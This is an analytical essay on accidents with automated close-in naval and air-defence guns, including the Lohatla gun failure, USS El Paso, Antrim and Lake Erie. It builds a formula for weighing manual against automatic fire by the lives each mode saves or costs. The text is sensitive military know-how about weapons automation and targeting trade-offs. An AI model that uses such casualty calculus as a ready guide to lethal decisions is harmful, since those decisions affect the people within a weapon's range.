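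A navy can also test whether its operators check recommendations before approving them. If only 1 recommendation in 100 is wrong, an operator who approves everything will be right 99 per cent of the time, so a good record is weak evidence that the operator checks. In a drill, instructors could add ten false recommendations that the operator has enough information to reject. An operator with an even chance of catching each one would approve all ten only about once in 1,000 drills, so anyone who did so would almost certainly be approving without checking. Instructors would also need to include real threats and count how many the operator refused or approved too late, because a crew that expects trick recommendations may hesitate when a missile is coming.

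## What happens when the weapon itself goes wrong

An operator who checks each recommendation can reject a false one, but the check can't help if the fault occurs after the order to fire, or if the gun goes off during a repair. Guns killed people aboard their own ships in such ways long before they had computers. *Casualties*, the Naval History and Heritage Command's list of American naval accidents, includes a gun that burst aboard USS Princeton in 1844, killing the secretaries of state and the navy, and another that went off as its breech closed in 1890, killing a sailor. A modern close-in gun can fire dozens of rounds before anyone reacts to such a fault.

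### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, nine South African soldiers died at the Lohatla training centre in the Northern Cape when an air defence gun swung out of line while firing. The gun was an Oerlikon GDF Mk 5, a towed weapon with two 35 mm barrels. A separate radar can direct it, or its crew can aim it.

Defence minister Lekota described the accident to parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). Eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, facing ground targets 1.5 to 2 km away. The battery was using live ammunition for the first time. The gun at the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others went on firing, which was normal practice. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left, pointing along the row, and one barrel fired a burst. Nine people died and 15 soldiers were injured.

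Accounts of the burst differ widely. Lekota's statement puts it at 15 to 20 shells in under a second, and *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) quotes him as saying it lasted one-eighth of a second. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) attributes to him a figure of eight shells in two seconds. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), a newspaper report from the day after the accident, describes hundreds of shells and an officer who risked her life trying to stop the gun before it emptied its magazines.

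The gun's rate of fire helps to test these accounts. Each barrel fires about 550 rounds a minute, or nine a second, so one barrel could fire only one or two shells in an eighth of a second and would need about two seconds to fire 15 to 20. Even both barrels together would take 11 seconds to fire 200. The most likely account is therefore that the gun fired 15 to 20 shells in about two seconds, which combines one official count with a duration from another report.

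### Was it a robot?

Much of the early coverage blamed a computer. The South African technology site ITWeb reported that the defence force was investigating a possible software glitch, although the spokesman it quoted assumed the problem was mechanical. Engadget's *Software glitch investigated as possible cause of deadly robot cannon incident* (2007) repeated ITWeb's claim that the gun had been under fully automatic control, for which it was apparently not designed. Boing Boing (2007) quoted a Wired story about machines that "start firing mysteriously on their own", and Time wrote of "robotic cannons". The gun does have a computerised sight and an automatic reloading system, so there was some basis for calling it robotic.

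However, Lekota had told parliament that all eight guns were set to manual. In this mode, the crew aims the gun at the target and then clamps the barrels in position, which involves even less automation than Phalanx's manual mode.

The military board of inquiry found a mechanical cause. On gun 124, the connection between a "hand-motor actuator" selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken (Semono 2008, *Lekota*). The lever's name suggests it switches the turning mechanism between a hand crank and a motor. If so, a broken connection could leave the motor engaged after the crew had selected the crank, but the published findings don't explain the sequence. Engelbrecht reports that the board and the police ruled out a software fault and human negligence.

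The published findings therefore don't support the story of a robot gun. They also don't state which setting the crew was using, so the evidence for the manual setting is Lekota's statement, made before the board reported. Jim O'Halloran of Jane's, a publisher of military reference works, had already said that the gun was "not a robot gone out of control", according to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007). He suggested a different mechanical fault, in which a shell jammed in the breech goes off and ignites the rest of the ammunition.

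Requiring a person's approval would not have prevented these deaths, because the crew had already decided to fire, and had chosen the right target, before the barrels moved. A supervisor with a stop control could have done little more. The gun fired nine shells a second, so a supervisor who took 1.5 seconds to react would have stopped only the last few. The soldiers had no time to take cover either, because a shell travels the 140 metres from one end of the row to the other in about an eighth of a second.

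On the gun's electric setting, a computer keeps the barrels within boundaries the crew sets in advance. The clamp is supposed to hold them still on the manual setting, which may therefore have left the crews with one less protection. However, the computer might not have been able to hold a gun with a broken turning mechanism.

### Ten guns with broken pins

Inspectors found sheared pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type. If a battery had drawn eight guns at random from the 48, the chance that at least one had a sheared pin would have been

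1 − (38/48 × 37/47 × … × 31/41) ≈ 87 per cent.

Scharre's warning about faults shared across a fleet therefore applies to steel parts as well as software. But a sheared pin alone probably doesn't make a gun swing. Two days before the accident, another battery had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each of eight guns without trouble. Something else may have to go wrong too, perhaps during a repair.

A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country. Lekota said the manufacturer had not told South Africa about this or explained how to maintain or correct the pins. Inspectors can only find a worn part if they know to look for it, so a report of that first failure might have protected the soldiers at Lohatla better than any change to how the crew ordered fire.

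The defence force stopped firing all its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns until it knew the cause, according to a parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly. The board recommended inspecting and maintaining the guns before crews resumed training on them, redesigning them for safer handling, and testing them again before the army accepted them back. Army Technology, which calls the fault a design flaw, reports that the army later ordered spare parts for the same model.

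### Stops and firing cut-outs

A broken connection explains why the gun turned, but not why it could turn far enough to point at the other crews. Richard Young, head of the South African defence company CCII, told Engelbrecht that the gun's end-stops, which keep it from turning outside a chosen arc, were apparently not in place. He said end-stops also disconnect the gun's electrical and hydraulic systems. He considered fitting them a standard precaution and was sure there had been negligence.

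The public evidence doesn't settle Young's dispute with the board and the police. By mid-January 2008 the board had completed its report but not published it, according to Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). In Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, an opposition politician was still demanding that Lekota's successor release it. He asked about static safety pins that limit the gun's firing area, which may be the end-stops Young had in mind. Both explanations could be right, since a gun that starts turning because of a mechanical failure can keep turning if a stop is missing.

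An end-stop also has to be strong enough to stop the gun. In a quotation reproduced in Slashdot's *Robotic Cannon Loses Control, Kills 9* (2007), Young says he saw a gun go out of control several times during earlier trials. Staff had put a steel pole on each side of it, with a rope between the poles, and the gun eventually knocked them down. The account is second-hand but plausible for a mount that weighs more than six tonnes.

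A gun on a ship may need to turn past a friendly vessel to reach a missile on the other side, so a solid stop on its rotation is often impractical. A firing cut-out lets the mount turn but breaks the firing circuit while the barrels point into a blocked sector. The sector needs a margin because the gun takes a moment to stop firing. If a Phalanx mount is turning at 115 degrees a second and keeps firing for a tenth of a second after the barrels enter the sector, they will move 11.5 degrees into it and fire seven or eight rounds.

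The cut-out also needs to measure correctly where the barrels are pointing. Technicians found a wrongly connected wire in the circuit that measured the elevation of USS Stark's Phalanx. There is no evidence that this caused harm, but a similar fault could make a cut-out treat a dangerous angle as safe. A separate switch on the mount would guard against this, though a fixed switch can't follow a moving friendly ship.

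### Two rounds over Pearl Harbor

On 5 May 1994, sailors were testing the firing circuit of the port-side Phalanx on the cruiser USS Lake Erie, berthed in Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, during routine maintenance when the gun fired two depleted uranium rounds. The Navy believes they landed in undeveloped mountains near the town of Aiea, and nobody reported injuries or damage.

The Navy's legal investigators concluded that the crew had not properly carried out the inspections required before and after firing. Two rounds had stayed in the ammunition drive unnoticed. The choice between manual and automatic mode made no difference, because there was no engagement to approve and the sailors were activating the firing circuit on purpose, believing the gun was empty.

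Two inspections are much safer than one if they are independent. If each misses a leftover round one time in 100, both will miss it one time in 10,000. But if a rushed crew skips both inspections one time in 50, it will miss a leftover round at least that often. Having different people carry out the two inspections would make it less likely that the same habit affects both.

Sailors can also disconnect the ammunition feed during a test and point the barrels in a safe direction. A safe direction is hard to find in a harbour, which usually has ships on one side and a town on the other.

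The Lohatla gun had just come out of repair, and the one on Lake Erie was undergoing maintenance. Two cases are too few to prove a pattern, but extra care during and just after maintenance makes sense. After a repair, a crew could fire a short test burst while everyone nearby is behind cover and the neighbouring guns are silent. The test would delay training only slightly, but a ship under attack would hardly have time for it.

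### A falling drone

During a live-fire exercise off the American east coast in October 1989, the amphibious cargo ship USS El Paso fired her Phalanx at a target drone and hit it. As the drone fell towards the sea, the gun still classed it as a threat and fired at it again. Rounds struck the bridge of the amphibious assault ship USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer.

The drone's fall may have made the second burst more dangerous than the first. Suppose a drone is 1 km from the gun and 100 metres above the sea, and a friendly ship is 2 km away in the same direction. Ignoring air drag and the height of the gun, rounds aimed at the drone would pass over the ship at a height of about 190 metres. If the gun follows the drone down to 10 metres, the rounds reach the ship at about 12 metres and can hit it. A direction that was safe for the first burst may therefore be unsafe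 a few seconds later. Public accounts don't give the positions of the two ships, so this is only a possible explanation.

A human decision could well have saved a life here. If the crew had needed to order the second engagement separately, someone who had seen the drone break up would have had an obvious reason to refuse. It is unclear from the accounts which mode El Paso's gun was in, although the repeated engagement suggests automatic fire. Requiring an order only before the first burst would not have been enough, because the crew intended to shoot at the drone.

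A better test of whether the target has been disabled might have the same effect. The gun's computer could check for free fall, but a falling object drops only about 5 metres in the first second, and a diving missile also loses height quickly. Many anti-ship missiles fly so low that they would hit the water before the test was complete. The computer could also wait one second before firing again, but that delay is harder to accept in an attack than in an exercise.

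A firing cut-out towards Iwo Jima would have worked in either mode, provided it covered low angles as well as the right direction. An exercise plan that kept other ships out from behind the target would also have worked in either mode. Planners have to allow for the full range of the rounds, as USS Jarrett's hits on the Missouri showed.

### Debris from a successful hit

On 10 February 1983 the frigate USS Antrim fired her Phalanx at a target drone off the American east coast. The gun hit the drone at close range, but debris bounced off the sea and struck the ship. Leftover fuel from the drone started a fire, and a civilian instructor aboard was killed.

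Nobody needed to prevent this engagement. An operator in manual mode would have approved it, and a late approval could have made matters worse.

The distance that debris travels depends on the target's speed and height. An object at height h takes √(2h/g) seconds to fall to the sea, where g is 9.8 m/s². If a missile is flying level when it breaks up, and air drag is ignored, the wreckage covers the following distances before it reaches the water:

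| Height of the missile | At 300 m/s | At 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | about 190 m | about 575 m |
| 5 m | about 300 m | about 910 m |
| 15 m | about 525 m | about 1,575 m |

These are upper estimates because light fragments slow down quickly, though an engine or a warhead slows much less. They suggest that stopping a missile 210 metres out, as the original Phalanx specification required, leaves little margin even against a subsonic missile. Wreckage from a missile flying 2 metres above the water would fall just short of the ship, while heavy pieces from one at 5 metres could hit it directly. Debris can also kill after it hits the water, as the Antrim accident showed.

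In an exercise, planners can direct the drone past the ship instead of at it, load as little fuel as possible and keep people off the exposed decks. But a drone that flies past gives the gun less realistic practice, and one that goes off course may still fly straight at the ship. In combat, the main protection is to hit the missile further out, which favours automatic fire whenever an operator would cause a delay.

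### Missed shots over towns

The land version of Phalanx fires shells that self-destruct to protect people under the line of fire, but some will fail to explode. If, for illustration, 1 per cent failed, a four-second burst of 300 shells over a town would drop three live ones on it. The shells that do explode still scatter fragments.

The shells explode only when their tracer burns out, after about 3.8 seconds, which suits high targets better than low ones. A shell fired steeply at a mortar bomb is far above the houses by then. But a shell that misses a drone just above the rooftops may hit a building within a second or two, before the tracer burns out. A blocked sector can protect a tall building or a hospital, but it has the same drawback as at sea.

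Guns have been used heavily against drones in recent fighting. In May 2025 Pakistan's army deployed an older version of the Lohatla gun during its conflict with India, and Pakistani defences as a whole reportedly brought down 77 drones. There appears to be no public investigation of a gun malfunction or of damage from stray rounds in 2025 or 2026, in that conflict or elsewhere. The lack of investigations is weak evidence that the guns are safe, because in a town under attack it can be hard to tell whether damage came from a defending gun's shells or from the drones, and armed forces have little reason to publicise damage done by their own guns.

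An operator's judgement may be more useful against a slow drone over a town than against a missile at sea. A drone flying at 50 m/s takes 40 seconds to cover 2 km, so the operator may have time to hold fire until it is over a park or a river, where the wreckage and any explosives it carries would fall away from houses. Engineers could build a map of such places into an automatic gun, but the map wouldn't show whether a park was full of people.

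## Which mode gives the lower total risk

In the publicly known cases, firing accidents with Phalanx guns killed six people, and one missed engagement killed 37. The table lists only accidents, so it leaves out USS Gravely's success in 2024.

| Year | Ship | Mode | Kind of accident | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | USS Antrim | Unclear | Debris from a target drone that the gun had hit | 1 |
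| 1987 | USS Stark | Standby | Missed engagement | 37 |
| 1989 | USS El Paso, hitting USS Iwo Jima | Unclear, probably automatic | Wrongful engagement (second burst at a falling drone) | 1 |
| 1991 | USS Jarrett, hitting USS Missouri | Disputed, possibly automatic | Wrongful engagement (decoy) | 0 |
| 1994 | USS Lake Erie | Neither (maintenance test) | Unintended firing | 0 |
| 1994 | Cheng Kung | Disputed | Wrongful engagement (towing aircraft) | 4 |
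| 1996 | Yugiri | Fired on an officer's order | Wrongful engagement (towing aircraft) | 0 |

None of the 43 deaths comes from a case in which the gun was indisputably in manual or automatic mode, although the totals seem to favour automatic fire by about six to one. Stark's gun was in standby, the two Taiwanese inquiries disagree about Cheng Kung's, and the mode is unclear for Antrim and El Paso. Even Jarrett's mode is uncertain, because The War Zone's *Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737* describes its gun as fully automatic, while the Department of Defense mentions only automatic target acquisition.

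All six deaths from firing accidents happened during exercises, while the 37 deaths on Stark happened on patrol. A rule about which mode to use on patrol would therefore have prevented none of the six. The totals also depend heavily on single events. Including the nine soldiers killed by a different type of gun at Lohatla would raise the firing-accident total from six to 15, and accidentally shooting down one airliner with 150 people aboard would raise it well above the 37 deaths on Stark.

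### What the table leaves out

Comparing the two modes fairly requires knowing how many hours the guns spent in each. Suppose three of the four wrongful engagements happened in automatic mode and one in manual mode. If the guns were in automatic for 75 per cent of the time they were live, the two modes had the same rate per hour. If they were in automatic for only 5 per cent of that time, the automatic rate was 57 times as high. No navy has published the hours, so the four accidents cannot show whether the rates differed.

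Combat records add little evidence. American warships in the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz have faced hundreds of missiles and drones in recent years, but Osborn writes in *Ocean Warrior Defenses* that few seem to have got close enough to need the innermost weapons. The War Zone called Gravely's shot the first reported use of a Phalanx against a Houthi threat. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that USS Spruance downed 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during this year's fighting with Iran. Such totals show that the ship's defences as a whole worked, but not how many targets came within the gun's range or whether a person decided to fire.

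Many accidents never become public, especially when nobody is hurt. The Naval Safety Center's *Afloat Weapons Negligent Discharges* reports that American ships fired a weapon unintentionally or in the wrong direction at least nine times in three years. The weapons ranged from machine guns to a long-range air defence missile, and it is unclear whether any was a Phalanx. The Navy classed all nine as near misses.

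Lists of accidents also differ in what they include. American Homefront Project (2025), reporting on the cruiser Gettysburg, gives the Vincennes in 1988 as the last accidental shootdown before Gettysburg's. That is reasonable for the US Navy's own ships, but it omits the jet that Yugiri shot down in 1996 and the two that Patriot shot down in 2003.

Captains choose the mode to suit the circumstances, which is the hardest problem to correct for. Stark's captain, who normally kept the gun in manual to protect harmless aircraft, told the Los Angeles Times that the rules at the time treated Iraqi aircraft as friendly. Cheng Kung's captain reportedly chose automatic engagement because he feared firing too late. If captains use manual mode when friendly aircraft are nearby and automatic mode when they expect missiles, each mode's record partly reflects those situations. Automatic mode could look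 safer than it is because crews avoid it near friendly aircraft, or more dangerous than it is because they use it in battle.

Tests could separate the effect of the mode from that of the circumstances, but the best-known Phalanx tests had a different purpose. According to NavWeaps, a prototype aboard the retired destroyer Alfred A. Cunningham shot down every missile fired at it. After Exocets hit British ships in the Falklands War, the US Navy put a Phalanx on another retired destroyer, the Stoddard, in November 1983 and tested it for a year, sometimes against live warheads. These trials help show whether the gun can hit a missile, but not how often a crew would have fired too late or how often the gun would have fired at a friendly aircraft.

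CNA wants states to compare accident rates. It gives none for close-in guns but cites an example from road traffic, where researchers could compare crash rates because companies had recorded how far their cars drove. Self-driving cars were five times as likely to be in a crash as conventional ones, although none of the crashes was their fault. A navy that counted only accidents in which the gun had broken its rules would make automatic fire look safer than it is.

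### The break-even formula

Even without published rates, it is possible to say what the answer depends on. Over a given period, automatic fire costs fewer lives than manual fire when

M × a × L > H × e × K.

The left side is the number of lives that automatic fire saves by stopping more missiles. M is the number of real missiles that come within the gun's range, a is the number of misses that automatic mode avoids per missile, and L is the number of lives lost when a missile hits. A missile that would get through in both modes adds nothing to a.

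The right side is the number of lives lost to extra wrongful engagements in automatic mode. H is the number of harmless tracks, meaning contacts that the gun could fire on but that pose no threat. The number of extra wrongful engagements per harmless track is e, and K is the number of lives lost in each engagement. An engagement doesn't count towards e if a person would have fired at the same aircraft.

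Dividing both sides gives the number of harmless tracks per missile at which the two modes are equally safe:

H/M = (a × L) / (e × K).

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose automatic mode stops 20 more of every 100 missiles than manual mode does, and each missile that gets through kills 40 people. Suppose it also wrongly fires on 15 more of every 1,000 harmless tracks, and each of those engagements kills three people. Automatic mode then saves an average of 8 lives per missile and loses 0.045 lives per harmless track, so the two modes break even at one missile per 178 harmless tracks. Automatic mode is safer only if missiles are more common than that.

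The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Harmless tracks per missile at break-even |
|---|---|
| None | 178 |
| Automatic mode avoids only 0.05 misses per missile | 44 |
| Automatic mode avoids 0.5 misses per missile | 444 |
| 0.001 extra wrongful engagements per harmless track | 2,667 |
| 0.05 extra wrongful engagements per harmless track | 53 |
| One wrongful engagement in 50 hits an airliner with 150 people aboard | 90 |
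| Every wrongful engagement kills 150 people | 3.6 |

The answer therefore varies about 700-fold across assumptions that are hard to rule out. The rate of 0.015 is probably much too high for ordinary traffic. At that rate, a gun would fire on 15 more of every 1,000 harmless tracks in automatic mode than in manual, and no navy would tolerate that.

The values of H and e also depend on what counts as a harmless track. The War Zone's article describes a video in which a Phalanx on an American landing ship swings its barrels to follow a passing Boeing 737, then lowers them. The writer thought there was no real danger, since the gun fires without approval only in fully automatic mode. Counting every aircraft the gun points at as a harmless track gives a larger H and a smaller e than counting only aircraft that pass the full threat test. Either definition works as long as both numbers use it.

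An inattentive operator affects both sides of the formula. Suppose the operator does nothing in a fifth of engagements and the gun stops every missile it fires at. Manual mode then lets through a fifth of the missiles, while automatic mode fires at an extra fifth of the harmless tracks that pass the threat test. If 7.5 per cent of harmless tracks pass, that is 0.015 extra firings per harmless track, as in the example. An operator who did nothing half the time would raise a and e by the same factor and leave the break-even at 178. Poor attention therefore makes the choice of mode matter more but doesn't change which mode is safer. Slow decisions can change which is safer, because an operator who checks a missile correctly but orders fire too late increases only a.

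Scharre's warning about rarer but more damaging failures corresponds to a lower e and a higher K in the formula. If automatic mode caused half as many extra wrongful engagements as in the example, but each killed five times as many people because the gun went on to fire at more aircraft, the break-even would fall from 178 to 71.

### A ship under attack

Suppose four missiles reach the gun in one night while 40 harmless tracks come within its range. That is ten harmless tracks per missile, far below the break-even ratio of 178. With the example's numbers, automatic fire would save an average of 32 lives and kill about two people. It would be the worse choice only if wrongful engagements were much deadlier. If each one killed 150 people, automatic fire would kill an average of 90. Airliners usually keep away from battles, but Iran Air Flight 655 flew over one.

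Friendly military aircraft are harder to keep away. According to TWZ, the pilot of the jet that Gettysburg shot down at first thought the cruiser's missile was meant for one of the Houthi drones or cruise missiles. But a person ordered that shot. If crews under attack make the same mistakes an automatic system would, automatic fire adds fewer wrongful engagements during an attack than on a quiet day.

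The result can be different over a whole deployment. Suppose a ship spends 100 days near the fighting, has 300 harmless tracks and faces one missile that gets through to the gun. Leaving the gun in automatic throughout saves 8 lives but causes 13.5 deaths, so manual mode is safer. Now suppose raids take up 5 per cent of the time, and 15 of the harmless tracks and the missile appear during them. Switching to automatic only for the raids still saves 8 lives but causes 0.7 deaths. If a fifth of such missiles came without warning, switching only for raids would save 6.4 lives on average, still far more than the 0.7 lost.

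### A busy strait in peacetime

A ship in a busy strait may meet thousands of harmless tracks for every missile. At the invented rates, with one missile per 5,000 harmless tracks, automatic fire would save 8 lives but cause 225 deaths. It would be safer only if it caused fewer than about one extra wrongful engagement per 1,900 harmless tracks.

The Gulf before the attack on Stark gives a rough idea of how rare attacks can be. Iraq flew 330 harmless missions there before two missiles hit the ship, which makes 165 harmless flights per missile. This ratio is close to the invented break-even figure only by coincidence. Most of those flights probably never came within a few kilometres of a Phalanx, so they weren't harmless tracks in the formula's sense. The count also omits the helicopters, patrol aircraft and other traffic that did come close. One attack is also far too few to establish a rate.

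Airliners add less to the risk than the loss of Iran Air Flight 655 might suggest, because the missile that shot it down had a much longer range. An airliner at its usual cruising height of about 10 km is beyond the maximum range of a Phalanx round. On a standard 3-degree approach, it descends below 1.5 km, the gun's effective range, only in the last 29 km before the runway. A ship near a coastal airport would have to take that traffic into account, but one in the middle of a wide strait might have no airliners within range.

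A wrongful engagement in peacetime can also start a war. No one can measure that chance well, but if it were even 1 in 1,000, and the war killed 10,000 people, each wrongful engagement would cause another ten deaths on average. The break-even would then fall from 178 to 41.

Manual mode is therefore probably the better choice in a busy strait unless there is a specific warning, but it still requires someone at the panel. Leaving the gun in standby, as on Stark, gives up the protection of both modes.

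### A gun beside a town

The land version of the gun faces rockets, mortar shells and drones that often kill nobody, so the average number of lives lost per hit, L, may be well below one. Firing at even a hostile target also endangers people on the ground, because fragments and unexploded shells fall on the town. If each burst kills G people on the ground on average, stopping one more rocket saves a net L − G lives instead of L.

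Suppose an average hit kills 0.5 people, a burst kills 0.05, and automatic mode stops an extra 0.2 rockets for each one fired at the base. Automatic mode then saves 0.09 lives per rocket. If the most likely wrongful engagement is a medical helicopter with five people aboard, and automatic mode again causes 0.015 more wrongful engagements per harmless track, it kills 0.075 more people per harmless track. The two modes are therefore equally safe at about 1.2 harmless tracks per rocket. Automatic fire would be safer during a heavy barrage with no aircraft nearby, but it would quickly lose its advantage once helicopters began evacuating the wounded.

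A bombardment of crowded housing would change the result. If each hit killed ten people, automatic fire would save about two lives per rocket, and the break-even would rise to 27 harmless tracks. But a slow drone leaves more time for a human decision, which reduces *a* and favours manual mode. If a burst over the town is likely to kill more people than the target would, the crew should not fire in either mode.

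The strobe lights that warn people to take cover reduce deaths per hit in both modes. Good shelters also weaken the case for automatic fire, because each rocket that gets through does less harm.

### Malfunctions

A mechanical or electrical failure can make a loaded gun fire or turn the wrong way in either mode. If the gun is loaded and live for the same number of hours, with the same amount of maintenance, the expected deaths from malfunctions are about equal and cancel out of the comparison. They differ only if one mode leads crews to keep the gun live for longer. With X for the additional deaths from malfunctions in automatic mode, the condition becomes

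M × a × L > H × e × K + X.

Suppose a captain who trusts automatic mode keeps the gun live for an extra 4,000 hours a year, and a malfunction that kills two people happens once in a million live hours. X is then 0.008 lives a year. At 8 lives saved per missile, one missile in a thousand years would offset that loss. These figures are invented too, but they suggest that malfunctions will rarely determine which mode is safer unless the gun is very unreliable or is near crowds.

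An unloaded gun removes the danger. Jalopnik's *Watch As This Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* describes a video of an empty Phalanx on the landing ship USS Germantown trying to engage a friendly Harrier jet making a practice attack run. The writer thought the gun had stopped where it would otherwise have hit the ship's own mast. If the gun had been loaded, the pilot's survival would have depended on the mode and the crew.

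Unintended firings may depend less on how long a gun is loaded than on how often people handle it. The Naval Safety Center says that all nine of its cases occurred during changes in a weapon's readiness, planned maintenance or scheduled exercises, and none in battle. The weapons worked as designed, but the crews made mistakes, in several cases because poor planning had made them feel rushed. If a captain has the gun unloaded every evening for safety, the crew has two more chances a day to make such a mistake, once when unloading it and once when reloading it.

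### What a clean record can show

A navy might cite the many friendly aircraft that have passed its guns in automatic mode without being fired at, but the strength of this evidence depends on the number of aircraft. As in the earlier calculation for drone-recognition programs, if there are no failures in n comparable trials, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

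The rule is only approximate for small numbers. If the prototype on the Cunningham had shot down ten missiles out of ten, the rule would give an upper limit of 30 per cent on its failure rate, while the exact calculation gives 26 per cent. Gravely's single success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent.

The trials also have to be varied and independent. Ten ships running the same software don't provide ten independent tests for a fault in it.

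The rule and the break-even formula together give the amount of testing each setting requires. With the example's figures for lives and missed missiles, automatic mode is safer if e is below 8/3 divided by the number of harmless tracks per missile. To be 95 per cent confident of that, a navy needs about 1.1 times as many clean passes as there are harmless tracks per missile. The ship under attack, with ten harmless tracks per missile, needs 12 clean passes, and the ship in the strait, with 5,000, needs more than 5,600. Crews could safely collect many of these passes with unloaded guns.

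Measuring the benefit of automatic fire takes far fewer trials. If operators order fire too late in 20 of 100 realistic drills, the true rate of late orders is probably within about 8 percentage points of 20 per cent. A simulation like the one at the Navy's Dahlgren laboratory could show which of those delays would have let a missile through. The number of missiles a ship will face is harder to estimate, because it depends on the enemy's plans, and a captain has to judge it from intelligence that may be wrong.
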